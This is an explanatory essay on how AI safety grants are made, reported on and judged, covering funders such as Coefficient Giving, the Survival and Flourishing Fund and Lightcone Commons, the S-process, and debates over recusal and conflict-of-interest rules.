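# Self-reporting, information asymmetry and conflicts of interest in evaluating AI safety grants

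## How safety grants are made, reported on and judged

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Alignment research, one part of it, tries to get these systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. AI companies and governments employ some safety researchers, and philanthropic funders support many of the others. Philanthropic grants range from a few months' living costs for one person to many millions of dollars for an institute. A grantmaker is a person or body that decides or recommends which projects receive money, and a grantee is whoever receives it.

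Grantees nearly always know more than grantmakers about how good their work is and how much effort goes into it, a gap economists call an information asymmetry. To narrow it, grantmakers rely on self-reports, which are grantees' own accounts of what a grant achieved, given in progress reports, surveys, renewal applications or phone calls. The field is small, so the other people competent to check these accounts are often the grantee's friends, colleagues or housemates, or have applications of their own before the same funder. Such people have a conflict of interest, which is a private tie or stake that could sway a decision, or that a reasonable observer could think might sway it.

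Funders and their critics disagree about how to address these problems. Some would rely on judges close to the work, even those with ties to the people they fund, because those judges know things that outsiders cannot learn. Others would separate judges from the people they fund and accept that the judges will know less. Another proposal is to rely less on plans and promises, and to have outsiders judge, and perhaps pay for, work after it is finished.

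### The funders in late 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded AI safety since 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested in it (Berger and Oehlsen, *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*). Its staff find most grantees themselves and only occasionally run an open call, according to its *Grantmaking Process*. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far was $160 million, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026).

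The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds, chiefly for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It recruits evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, to assess projects and publishes their recommendations, but it does not hand out the money itself. In 2025 twelve recommenders recommended $34.33 million in grants, well above the $10–20 million the organisers had expected, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. For 2026 the fund planned rounds totalling $20–40 million, some of it in separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

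People with small projects and no connections used to usually apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled many donors' money and took applications from anyone at any time. Between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, by EA Funds' count, an average of about $43,000 each. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons for the closure. Other funders had started funding the same kind of work, and the fund managers (the people who investigate and vote on a pooled fund's grants) had other work they thought more valuable. Unusual grants also created legal trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund.

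About $3.7 million remained. The outgoing managers kept control of three-quarters of it and gave the rest as a seed grant to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page.

Much of the money that the old managers kept is going through Lightcone Commons, a platform that one of them, Oliver Habryka, launched in the summer of 2026. Funders on the platform see a shared pool of applications and can defer to evaluators they trust. Habryka expected the first round to give out $15–25 million, with recommendations due around October 23 and further rounds every three months. Manifund, a smaller charity, gives budgets to individual experts it calls regrantors. Manifund reports that thirteen of them gave away $2 million in 2025.

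### How the S-process divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons both use the S-process, in which evaluators state how much they value funding each project and software divides the money accordingly. The S stands for "simulation", because funders can simulate the results of deferring to different evaluators.

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each evaluator draws a curve for each project showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve normally falls, since a project's first $50,000 tends to matter more than its fifth $50,000. Software then allocates the evaluator's budget, giving each dollar to the project where it would do the most good according to the curves.

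In a hypothetical case, an evaluator has $120,000 to divide between a training programme and a lone researcher. She values the first dollar to the programme at 10 points and the first dollar to the researcher at 6, and each $10,000 a project receives lowers the value of its next dollar by one point. The programme gets the first $40,000, which brings the value of its next dollar down to 6 points. The two projects then split the remaining $80,000 equally, so the programme ends up with $80,000 and the researcher with $40,000. One more dollar to either would be worth 2 points.

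The funder also draws curves, for evaluators instead of projects, and can adjust the final amounts. On Lightcone Commons, evaluators and funders enter an order of priority, and participants who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to the total each is giving away. In Habryka's example, one funder is willing to support a project until it has received $100,000, and another until it has received $150,000. They share the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone. If the first were giving away $3 million in the round and the second $1 million, they would pay $75,000 and $25,000 of the shared amount, so each would pay $75,000 in total.

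The results depend on the numbers that people enter. If the researcher deserved 2 points and got 6, the software will carry that mistake through to the payment. Evaluators also differ a great deal. In the 2025 round, one group of six recommended $12,000 for Encode, an AI policy organisation, while a group of three recommended $504,000. For SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the six recommended $754,000 and the three recommended nothing. Some of that gap may reflect the groups' different briefs, or a reluctance to add money where others had already given it, though the Survival and Flourishing Fund notes that evaluators often strayed outside their briefs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) tells applicants that the outcome of each round varies with who reviews it.

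### One grant from application to renewal

A hypothetical researcher applies to several funders at once for $80,000 to work alone for a year. She plans to test whether probes, small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activity, can detect when the model is lying. The funders' practices in this example are real.

The form at Lightcone Commons has four required sections: what the applicant is working on, what she would do with the money, who is involved, and logistics. She includes a graph from a pilot experiment in which her probe caught nine out of ten lies. She knows that she ran eleven versions of the experiment and only this one worked, and how much of the idea came from a collaborator who has since moved on. She could leave all of this out and the application would still look honest. Habryka describes evaluation as often "adversarial", since applicants have a reason to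 oversell themselves.

Hidden quality creates a risk of adverse selection. When a funder cannot tell strong candidates from weak ones, it has to offer both the same terms, which may appeal most to the weak ones. A researcher with excellent results may already have an offer from an AI company and never apply, while someone whose work has impressed nobody has good reason to apply to many funders. Requiring more polished applications may not help, because it may just select for people who write well.

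So the fund manager asks for references. The researcher names two former co-authors and leaves out the supervisor who thought her careless. The co-authors know far more about her than the fund manager does, and what they say on the phone may be the best evidence anyone will get before the decision. They also like her, and one of them hopes to work with her next year. (If one of them sat on the fund's committee, its conflict rules would come into play.)

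Funders differ in how closely they examine applications at this stage. An investigation at Coefficient Giving typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, after which the investigator writes up the case for senior colleagues. Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund must at least skim every application that has already won a small advance grant, but they need not evaluate it in full. A new evaluator on Lightcone Commons should expect to spend at least 40–50 hours getting started. The platform solicits thousands of applications, but evaluators don't have to read them all, and 50 hours spread over a thousand applications would allow three minutes for each.

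Before deciding, the funder would also like to know whether she would do the research anyway. A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. If she would otherwise have lived on her savings and run the same experiments, the $80,000 bought very little, however good the experiments turn out to be. She knows how much she has saved. She probably also has a fair idea of which other funders are about to say yes, although shared pools of applications are making it harder to conceal this information from the funder.

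Individuals funded by Coefficient Giving in 2024 waited a median of 22 days between formal approval and payment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires individuals to first find a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives the grant on their behalf.

Once the grantee has the money, the funder cannot see whether she works fifty hours a week or fifteen, or whether she is working on something else, and she bears little of the resulting loss. This problem is called moral hazard. It can arise even if she is honest, because she might drift towards a question that is more fun, or easier to publish, than the one the funder cared about.

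Open Philanthropy's *Educational Scholarship Guidelines*, which cover grants to individuals for independent study and career changes, among other things, show how a funder tries to deal with one version of this problem. A grantee who takes a job part-way through must tell the funder, and then either extend the work or return part of the money. In the worked example, someone with $30,000 for six months of full-time study takes a 20-hour-a-week job for the last two months. She can study for a seventh month or pay back $5,000. By the same arithmetic, our researcher would owe $10,000 if she took a half-time job for the last three months of her year. The rule is fair, but it depends on her to report the job even though doing so would cost her that money.

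Six months in, she writes a progress report. Her probe worked on one language model and failed on two others, and she writes that the method "does not yet generalise". That sentence would be true whether she had spent four months on careful tests or abandoned some broken code after a weekend. The fund manager could ask for the code and the experimental logs, but somebody who understands probes would have to spend days reading them.

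Around the tenth month she applies for a second year of funding. Her account of the first year is both the funder's main evidence about how the grant went and her pitch for the next one. She knows whether she still believes in the project or mostly needs the salary. A renewal investigation at Coefficient Giving focuses on progress since the previous grant and can be faster and simpler than the original investigation. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, she would submit a new application to a changed set of recommenders. New recommenders owe her no loyalty, which is an advantage, but they may never have seen what she promised the first time.

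### What funders ask grantees to report

By default, Coefficient Giving requires no formal written reports, with exceptions mostly for legal reasons. Grants to individuals, to companies, to foreign organisations without American tax-exempt status and for lobbying typically require a brief narrative or financial report, so our researcher would probably have to write one. For most grants, the investigator also checks in periodically, commonly every six months, by phone or with a form to fill in. Some grants, especially small ones, involve no check-in.

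The people who decide whether to renew a grant may never read the grantee's compulsory reports. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* describes reports that some organisations owe to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pays out certain grants on Coefficient Giving's recommendation. Coefficient Giving's staff typically never see these reports, do not use them in renewal decisions, and advise grantees to spend as little time on them as possible. The reports exist to satisfy a regulator, and the funder learns mainly from conversations between the grantee and one programme officer. A good programme officer can ask awkward follow-up questions that no form contains, but nobody outside the conversation can check the answers later.

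The Survival and Flourishing Fund has no reporting requirements of its own and generally does not track what grantees do after a grant, but the organization that pays the grant may set terms. The template award letter for companies, *SFC Grant Terms and Conditions*, includes a clause on reports with the details left blank.

Manifund has the most definite reporting schedule of the four. Under its grant agreement, recipients must submit a progress report every six months if Manifund requests one, and a final report when the grant expires. Manifund can withhold payment or demand repayment if a recipient spends the money on anything other than the grant's purpose. EA Funds, which runs the Transformative AI Fund, has committed to reporting to donors and plans quarterly public reports on what the fund supports and why, the first before the end of 2026. It also says it has a team that tracks the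 outcomes of applications. Neither its launch announcement nor the fund's page sets a timetable for reports from grantees.

Negligence is at most part of the reason that reporting requirements are light. Reports take up research time, and a funder who expects to learn little from them has some reason not to ask for them. But light requirements mean that much of what funders know about past grants is what the grantees chose to mention.

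Funds then pass those accounts on to their own donors, whom they have to persuade and who know even less than they do. Manifund's 2026 appeal for money lists some of its best grants, including $7,200 that paid for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. The appeal quotes Long's final report, which called the grant "absolutely clutch". Better evidence in the same passage is that Long went on to found an organisation, Eleos AI, which raised more than $2 million from other funders and carried out welfare evaluations of a commercial model. An outsider can check those facts, but it is harder to establish whether this would have happened without the $7,200. For that, the reader again has to rely on the word of Long and of the regrantor who chose him.

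### Why alignment research is hard to check

Every funder of research has trouble observing the quality of the work and the effort behind it. Both problems are worse in alignment research, mainly because failure is normal. EA Funds expects most of its grants to return little or nothing and counts on an occasional large success to justify the rest, an approach known as hits-based giving. A funder can therefore infer almost nothing from a null result about how hard the grantee worked.

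When research questions are very difficult, a null report gives a funder little evidence about whether the grantee worked hard. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 grantees barely work and find nothing, while the other 80 work hard but 72 of them also find nothing. Of the 92 grantees with null reports, 20 were idle, so a null report raises the probability of idleness only from 20 per cent to about 22. If the work were routine and nine in ten hard workers succeeded, only 8 of them would fail, and a null report would raise the probability to 20 in 28, or 71 per cent. A careful write-up of a failed experiment carries more information than a bare "nothing found", but only for a reader who can tell a careful write-up from a careless one.

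Results also take time to appear. Manifund has run its AI safety programme since 2023, and in 2026 it judged that enough time had passed to see how some early grants had turned out. Our researcher's renewal comes up after ten months, when the results may not yet be clear.

Good researchers change their plans, which makes it hard to judge a grant by its original proposal. In 2023 Manifund's regrantors gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, which began as a game. Its makers dropped the game and built open-source tools for studying the internal workings of AI models, which Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use. An evaluator who held them to the original proposal would have recorded a failure. But a grantee who changed direction out of boredom could report it in much the same words.

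Privacy removes another check on grants, because fund managers know about the private ones but outside critics do not and so cannot point out a bad one. Some work could be dangerous to describe in public, and some grantees have personal reasons for wanting privacy. In November 2021, *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (abergal and Jonas_, 2021) announced that applicants could ask the fund to publish nothing about their grant, and that for individuals the request would very rarely affect their chances. In the Long-Term Future Fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 327 grants paid, and 52 grantees who had asked for no public report and whose grants totaled $1.41 million. By contrast, Manifund's 2025 rules say that it publishes every grant, and suggest that people with private projects go to other funders.

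There is also a shortage of people to judge grants. Berger and Oehlsen write that AI safety lacks both the numbers and the institutions it needs, and contrast it with climate science, which has tens of thousands of researchers. The group that judges grants is much smaller still. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had 12 recommenders in 2025, Manifund had 13 regrantors, and Lightcone Commons named seven confirmed evaluators for its first round. At least two people, Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, hold two of these 32 seats each. Excluding staff, the funders themselves and those who make the small advance grants, roughly thirty people had a large say over more than $50 million. Several run or work for organisations that seek money from the same sources. Soares, for example, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was recommended $1.6 million in the 2025 round.

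Few of those thirty are likely to specialize in probes. Someone who could tell in an afternoon whether our researcher's experiments failed for good reasons probably works on probes too, and may well know her.

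## The case for relying on judges close to the work

A funder could let someone who understands probes judge a researcher who works on them, even if the two are friends. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, gave the fullest defence of this approach in his 2016 essay "Hits-based Giving". In 2020 Oliver Habryka, then a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, applied the same reasoning to the fund and argued that managers should seldom have to withdraw from decisions about people they know.

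### Betting on rare successes

Karnofsky judges grants by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. He would see a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths and a $1 million grant with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 as equally good. A funder who thinks this way can back work that is more than 90 per cent likely to fail. Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy had backed work of this kind. One of his examples is Katharine McCormick, who by one historian's account was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, when the subject was highly controversial.

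If the best projects have little strong evidence behind them beforehand, and many experts may think them misguided, several ordinary safeguards would screen them out. A funder who has to convince outsiders will also come to favour projects that are easy to explain. Open Philanthropy has described this problem among programme officers, the specialists who choose grants in a particular field. They can end up recommending what they can easily justify instead of what they think best, which wastes much of their expertise.

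Karnofsky would rely on deep knowledge of the field, which staff should either acquire themselves or get through a high-trust relationship with someone who has it. When a project looks exciting at first glance, other funders have probably noticed it too. They may be about to pay for it, in which case another funder's money adds little, or they may have turned it down for good reasons that a newcomer can't see. Someone who knows the field well can tell which is true. For similar reasons, Karnofsky wanted few people involved in each decision and, ideally, the best-informed person to make it.

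People who know a field that well tend to have friends in it. Karnofsky belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and he lived with people who shared that interest. If he had asked his friends not to advise him or apply for money, he would have lost the input of some of the people whose opinions he valued most. He admitted that such friendships greatly raised the risk of biased decisions. He therefore wanted his staff to tell decision-makers about their connections, look for the best counter-arguments, ask themselves how a relationship might be distorting their view, consult colleagues who had no ties, and understand the main issues themselves where they could. Even so, some grants would have strong support from friends and little from anyone else, and he thought refusing to make them would carry an "unacceptable cost".

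In a hypothetical example, a fund can afford twenty grants. One project on its list will turn out to be worth 1,000 points, and the others are worth 5 each. If the managers waste five grants on friends whose projects achieve nothing, the fund loses 25 points. If a strict recusal rule cuts the chance of funding the big success from 50 to 40 per cent, the fund loses about 100 on average. But this comparison assumes that the friends displace only ordinary projects. If the big success is a stranger's project, and favouritism cuts its chance of funding by the same ten percentage points, the fund also loses about 100. Rare successes make good judgement more valuable, but the example doesn't show whether applicants' friends have better judgement.

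*Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving's rewrite of the 2016 essay, drops the passage about friends and conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving still lets "the people closest to the work" shape most grants and wants its staff to build high-trust relationships. It now says that grant investigators forecast each grant's odds of success and track how the forecasts turn out. This could show that a manager is too hopeful about her friends, though slowly if successes are rare. If she gave every project a 5 per cent chance, 59 would have to fail in a row before the probability of such bad luck fell below one in twenty. She would find out sooner by forecasting nearer milestones.

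### What recusal costs a small fund

In *Request for Feedback* (2020), Habryka asked for comments on a draft conflict-of-interest policy. The draft treated a romantic partner or close relative as grounds for recusal, but not a housemate or close friend. Several readers thought this was too lax.

Habryka replied that the fund was small and all its managers worked part-time. For most grants, only one or two of them knew enough about the project and the people to assess it, and those were usually the managers most likely to have a conflict. The managers could spend at most about an hour together on each grant. In his experience, a recused manager stopped making the case for the grant, and the fund was much less likely to fund it if nobody else had the expertise to evaluate it.

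He also worried that a strict rule could discourage managers from helping researchers. Suppose a manager who understands probes had spent a week helping our researcher repair her experiments, and had learned how good her work was. Under the rule he would lose his vote on her grant, and she would lose her best-informed supporter. Next time he might keep his distance, and she might not ask for his help.

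Habryka's main example was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University whose launch Open Philanthropy funded. He believed that Open Philanthropy staff had worked on the projects that grew into CSET, that the centre could not have started without them, and that some later took jobs there. These staff would also have known the most about the grants, so he doubted that they had stayed out of the decisions.

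Open Philanthropy's description of the grant supports part of this account. Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years and called the grant an excellent bet within its hits-based framework. Helen Toner, one of CSET's founding team, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. (By mid-2020 she was also a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund.) Several conversations with leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking had also persuaded Open Philanthropy that they respected CSET's head, Jason Matheny. But the description does not mention recusal, and Habryka was guessing about it. The grant's investigator, Luke Muehlhauser, might have reached the same conclusion without the votes of anyone who had helped plan the centre.

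Open Philanthropy later gave another $42 million, which took the centre's total funding past $100 million, according to CSET. That suggests Open Philanthropy was satisfied, but it was judging its own earlier decision to fund the centre.

Habryka wanted the fund to treat votes from managers with conflicts of interest more cautiously. When a grant's only strong supporters had weak conflicts, the fund looked for more references and other outside evidence, and usually still took their votes into account. He considered a formal rule under which colleagues would give a conflicted manager's vote less weight, depending on how serious they thought the conflict was, but he feared that such a detailed rule would need rewriting every time the fund changed how it voted.

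### Could colleagues vote instead?

Ozzie Gooen, one of the critics, suggested that one manager could deal with the applicant while another made the decision, much as an employer can ask someone else to interview a candidate whom an employee has recommended. Friends would also feel less awkward, since they would not have to worry about the manager judging them. Jonas Vollmer argued that recusal need not lose any information, because the recused manager could tell the others what she knew before they voted. The others would also have to investigate the grant more thoroughly, which Habryka had said he wanted.

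Habryka doubted that the other fund managers could absorb what their colleague knew. An organisation whose members could spend hundreds of hours talking to each other might manage it, but a loose committee of part-timers would not. They would have to take her word for it or turn the grant down, so their votes would mostly reflect how much they trusted her. If four managers approve a grant because they trust one colleague's account, only one person has judged the grant, though four appear to have. Habryka thought this made the fund less accountable than letting her vote openly.

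A commenter called Larks accepted that description but argued that the policy has achieved nothing if the conflicted manager still decides in practice. Larks said the manager should leave the discussion as well as the vote, as a US Supreme Court judge does, and the other managers should do their own research. Larks thought this would also reduce an unfair bias towards people already in the community.

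Asya Bergal's experience gives some support to Habryka's point about information. Bergal, who chaired the fund from 2021 to 2023, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that when evaluators she considered weaker summarised applications for her, she could not tell how far to trust the summaries, so she felt she had to read the full applications herself. Those evaluators lacked expertise and had no conflict of interest, but a summary from an applicant's friend presents a similar problem, because it saves colleagues time only if they trust the friend to be fair as well as competent.

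Habryka is right only if one or two people have the relevant knowledge, their colleagues cannot acquire it in the time they have, and the conflicted manager's judgement, bias included, is still worth more than an outsider's. Discounting her vote, as he suggests, is also difficult, because colleagues who cannot assess the grant will struggle to tell whether her enthusiasm reflects the work or the friendship, and so have little basis for choosing a discount. More references will help if the referees come from outside her circle, but collecting them takes up the same limited time.

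Vollmer and Gooen's position depends on a second manager being able to learn enough with reasonable effort. Larks would exclude the conflicted manager from the discussion too, which means accepting that the fund will sometimes reject a good project because none of the remaining managers understands it. One anonymous commenter objected to this, arguing that nobody should miss out on a grant because of their personal life and that it was the fund's job to find a solution. Habryka replied that with so little time, a stricter policy would prevent at least some grants.

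Some of the disagreement in the *Request for Feedback* discussion was about whether people can judge their friends at all. One participant could not imagine voting objectively on a room-mate or close friend, especially one in desperate need of money. Another replied that chief executives often live with or befriend their closest colleagues and still make sensible decisions about moving or firing them. But a chief executive sees a colleague's work every day, and her company suffers if she keeps someone who is bad at the job. A fund manager sees much less of a grantee's work and may never find out that a grant was a mistake.

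Several members of one committee could also have conflicts over the same grant. Habryka expected that if managers had to recuse themselves over friendships, the fund would very often have only one manager left to vote. A commenter proposed choosing more managers from outside the San Francisco Bay Area's social scene. Habryka replied that he was already the only manager living there, so having managers live elsewhere had not solved the problem.

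### Part-time practitioners or full-time grantmakers

Karnofsky's judges were mostly full-time staff with friends in the fields they funded. The Long-Term Future Fund instead relied largely on people who made grants on the side and spent most of their time running organisations or doing research, the kind of work they wanted grantees to do. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, defended that choice in its closing announcement in 2026.

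Parikh doubts that full-time grantmaking is a good way to develop deep views. Grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing technical work. Without many years of earlier experience, they rarely understand an area well enough to back a promising idea that others overlook or look down on. They can also be slow to change course, because they have past commitments and have to look for information that practitioners run into every day. He concedes that dedicated staff help a great deal, particularly with processing many small grants.

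The part-time arrangement was under strain well before the fund closed. Bergal wrote that managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week. Applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, or about 17 a week. By then only one manager looked at most applications, with Bergal as a second check. She wrote that the fund had turned from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine". Habryka's answer to conflicts of interest had relied on colleagues who could question a manager's enthusiasm and discount her vote, but they now seldom discussed grants with each other.

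Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, replied to Bergal that the shortage of time made the fund insular. She said busy managers relied on their own networks and other people's impressions, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. She wanted the fund to be more willing to hire people with more time and less expertise. Bergal was fairly confident that hiring people with less expertise would lead to worse grants, though she could not say how much worse, or whether faster decisions might make up for it.

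Kagan's account undercuts part of Habryka's argument. Habryka took the shortage of hours as given and concluded that the fund had to trust the insiders it had. If Kagan is right, the managers depended on insiders because of that shortage, and a fund can reduce the dependence by paying for more hours. Both described what they had seen from inside the fund, and neither compared how the grants turned out.

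EA Funds chose a full-time team for the Transformative AI Fund. It attributes the recent success of its Animal Welfare Fund mainly to Karolina Sarek becoming full-time head and hiring a strong team. It also stresses speed and reliability, because applicants who wait too long may settle for a PhD or a safer job. Under the old arrangement, the median wait for a reply was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, and a few applicants waited far longer.

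Those are good reasons for a fund that handles many small grants, and Parikh, who advises the new fund, largely agrees with them, but they don't address his worry about depth. EA Funds is hiring an associate to spend more than 80 per cent of their time on grantmaking, and wants someone who knows AI well enough to have independent views. It is hard to know yet whether those views will stay up to date after several years of reading applications.

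Full-time staff will have conflicts too. Habryka argued in 2020 that investigators make friends in whatever field they fund, including global health and pandemic prevention. Lowe Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund, previously led AI grantmaking at another foundation and co-founded Impact Academy, so he already has his own network.

### Asking grantees for less

Funders who trust their judges' knowledge of people have less reason to demand detailed reports. Open Philanthropy at first expected to review every grant in depth. *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (2018), by Morgan Davis, explains that it gave up that plan because staff learned little from any one failed long shot, and because most grants for advocacy or field-building had produced neither a clear success nor a clear failure. For renewals, investigators instead returned to the questions they had raised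 at the start and scored their own earlier predictions.

Even a clear result could mislead. One grantee aimed to help 150 Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States in 2016 but helped only 58. Open Philanthropy decided not to renew the grant, largely because of this shortfall. After the grant ended, two of the participating farms secured 59 visas for Haitian workers, and Davis acknowledged that the decision might have been premature.

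The wider trust-based philanthropy movement also favours light reporting, but mainly because its supporters worry about funders' power over charities. The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project's *It’s time to address power and build equity in philanthropy* calls for simpler paperwork and multi-year grants that charities can spend as they see fit. It also tells funders to "do the homework" by taking responsibility for getting to know applicants. The project's *5 Myths and Facts 2024* (2024) argues that restricting grants carries its own risk, because it can stop a grantee from doing the most important work.

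Surveys of grantees give some idea of how much work reports take. The typical grant requires about 8 hours a year of monitoring, reporting and evaluation, and often 30 hours or more over its lifetime, according to the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Why Do We Bother*. Kevin Bolduc, who wrote the piece, notes that no regulation requires most of these reports and suggests that funders scrap the present system. The Center has also described a foundation whose grantees spent 5 to 10 hours on each report, though their quarterly payments depended only on handing it in. In Carleton University's *The Burden of Reporting*, one Canadian charity said it had stopped applying for grants under $10,000 because the reports often cost more than the grant was worth.

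Funders often do little with the reports they receive. In an earlier survey by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, nearly half of grantees said the funder had never discussed their report or evaluation with them. Some funders have moved to lighter forms of reporting. In another survey by the Center, just over two-thirds of funders accepted some alternative to the standard report, and 91 per cent of those took oral reports from at least some grantees.

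These figures come from philanthropy in general, and the hours are the grantees' own estimates. For our researcher, 8 hours would be less than half a per cent of a working year, which is little time to spend reporting on an $80,000 grant. The evidence that funders neglect reports is a stronger argument for dropping them, but it could equally be an argument for reading them. Grantees who discussed their reports with the funder found the process more helpful.

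*The Next Hurdle for Trust-Based Philanthropy*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, concluded that it was not yet known whether trust-based giving produces better work. The approach also takes funders more effort at the start, because they have to research applicants themselves instead of relying on paperwork. A manager with five hours a week may do that research by asking a friend about the applicant.

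## The case for separating judges from the people they fund

People who want stricter rules mostly accept that recusal can deprive a fund of some expertise. They think the loss is worth it for better decisions and for justified confidence among donors and applicants that the fund decides fairly. A commenter on Habryka's draft policy gave both reasons and thought funders often neglect the second. In the commenter's view, much of the damage comes from people losing trust in a process, whether or not anyone has misused it. The commenter proposed a "pub test" of whether the customers of an average pub would think the arrangement was legitimate or fishy.

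Open Philanthropy needed less public trust than the Long-Term Future Fund. As a commenter pointed out, it mainly advised a very small number of donors, who had a lot of influence over it and could presumably ask about private details. The Long-Term Future Fund took money from the public, and its donors knew only what the fund published.

Rejected applicants knew even less. The fund did not announce whom it had turned down, so Habryka did not plan to write conflict statements for those cases, and he conceded that this left many decisions without accountability. Yet a manager's ties can also hurt an applicant. Habryka's draft said managers should consider declaring an old feud with the applicant or work on a competing project. An applicant rejected because a manager disliked her would probably never find out.

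A conflict-of-interest policy can reassure people only if they can read it. Jeff Kaufman urged organisations to publish theirs. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people found charities, replied that its policy was in a staff handbook, and published it after his prompting. *COI policies for grantmakers*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that applicants who know the policy can notice when a funder breaks it.

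### Why good intentions may not be enough

Critics who doubt that managers can judge their friends fairly have a strong case in alignment research, where thin evidence leaves plenty of room for bias. Suppose a fund supports projects that score at least 6 out of 10, and a manager receives two very similar applications, one from a stranger and one from a friend. A reasonable reader could give either one anything from 4 to 8. The manager gives the stranger 5 and the friend 7, and may not notice that he read the two differently. A colleague who checked one application at a time would find nothing wrong, because each score is defensible. The manager might instead overcorrect and mark his friend down to 5 to prove his independence.

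Habryka acknowledged some of these pressures in his draft. He asked managers to consider speaking up if the applicant had once supported them through a hard time, if they had been through something intense with the applicant, such as a week-long silent retreat, or if they expected saying no to be unusually painful. An applicant in serious financial trouble was another reason for caution.

*COI policies for grantmakers* describes a problem that ordinary workplace rules, which deal with things like a contract for your brother's company or a romance with a co-worker, don't cover. A grantmaker's whole social circle may come to see him as a source of money for themselves and their friends, and people might start or stay in a relationship because it could help their funding. The post therefore recommends that grantmakers not date anyone they have funded, at least until some time has passed and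 one of them has changed roles. If a serious tie already exists, the programme should tell the grantee that somebody else will decide on her future applications. This protects her as well as the donors, because she no longer has to keep the grantmaker happy.

One critic of EA Funds took a harder line and thought it generally better not to fund a project meant to reduce the risk of human-caused catastrophe if it would get no money without the vote of the applicant's close friend. It is often very hard to tell whether such projects help or do harm, which makes self-deception easy.

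The possibility of harm changes the earlier calculation, in which a fund lost less by wasting five grants on friends than by requiring strict recusal. If one of the five also had a 10 per cent chance of doing 1,000 points of harm, the average loss would be 125 points from favouritism and about 100 from recusal, so recusal would be better. Which case is more realistic depends on how often safety projects do serious damage, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

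### What the rules require

In 2020 the Centre for Effective Altruism was drafting a conflict policy for all its funds. The policy covered fund managers who had a direct financial or professional relationship with an applicant, most obviously those who recommended money for their own organisation. Habryka drafted a supplement covering personal ties, which he sorted into three tiers.

In the lightest tier, a manager had to tell the other managers about his relationship with a close friend or with anyone he had worked with on a significant project. A close friend was someone he had spent about four hours a month with over the past year, alone or in a small group. He did not have to disclose ordinary friendships. A significant project was one with at least $10,000 at stake or more than 50 hours of work.

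In the middle tier, the fund would also disclose the tie publicly if the manager voted and the grant went ahead. This tier covered past romances that had been substantial, which might mean more than three dates or more than two weeks. It also covered cases where the manager's partner or very close friend worked for the applicant or received money from them. Only a current partner, a partner from the past year or a close relative was grounds for recusal.

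Any threshold like these is arbitrary, since a manager who spends three and a half hours a month with an applicant is hardly less biased than one who spends four. Commenters also worried that so much detail would backfire. A manager who declared nothing would in effect announce that he didn't consider the applicant a close friend, and a policy that mentioned drug-taking and sexual relationships might put off cautious donors.

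Habryka replied that vague policies fail where they are needed most. He wrote that more than half of the clearest cases he had seen of conflicts of interest leading to abuses of power came from romantic relationships, and that the organisations' general policies had done almost nothing about them. He offered the details only in private, so outsiders can't check his count. Still, a precise threshold has the clear advantage that people can show when somebody has broken it.

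EA Funds later set a stricter default for all its funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund. Vollmer, who then ran EA Funds, published a beta version of the internal policy. His successor confirmed that it was still the latest version, though he hoped to publish a more polished one. The policy counts close friendships, close working relationships, romances and shared homes as potential conflicts. A manager with a potential conflict tells the fund's chair, without having to say what kind of relationship it is, and by default withdraws from the discussion and the vote. The manager also gives up access to the evaluation document so that colleagues can write frankly, but they may still ask for the manager's opinion, as they would ask any referee.

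Managers who break the rule face anything from a warning to removal, and in severe cases EA Funds may take back the grant. But the policy allows exceptions, and those in charge seem to have granted them freely. Vollmer's successor said he and the fund chairs often suggested proceeding as usual, or letting a manager join the discussion without voting.

EA Funds' help page *Will the EA Infrastructure Fund make grants to Effective Ventures Foundation* has slightly different wording. It requires managers closely associated with a potential recipient to recuse themselves from advocating for it. A manager who may give an opinion but may not advocate will find that distinction hard to maintain, especially if he thinks the project is excellent.

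Under Open Philanthropy's policy, as it stood in 2025 before the organisation changed its name, grant investigators record possible conflicts of interest before anyone applies. Each investigator keeps a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and sources of income that might overlap with their grants, and updates it at least once a year. The legal team, consulting the organisation's leaders and sometimes the investigator, then identifies the conflicts that matter and decides how to handle each one. The investigator may only have to inform the people who approve the grant. For a more serious conflict, the legal team can bring in an independent reviewer or remove the investigator from the grant.

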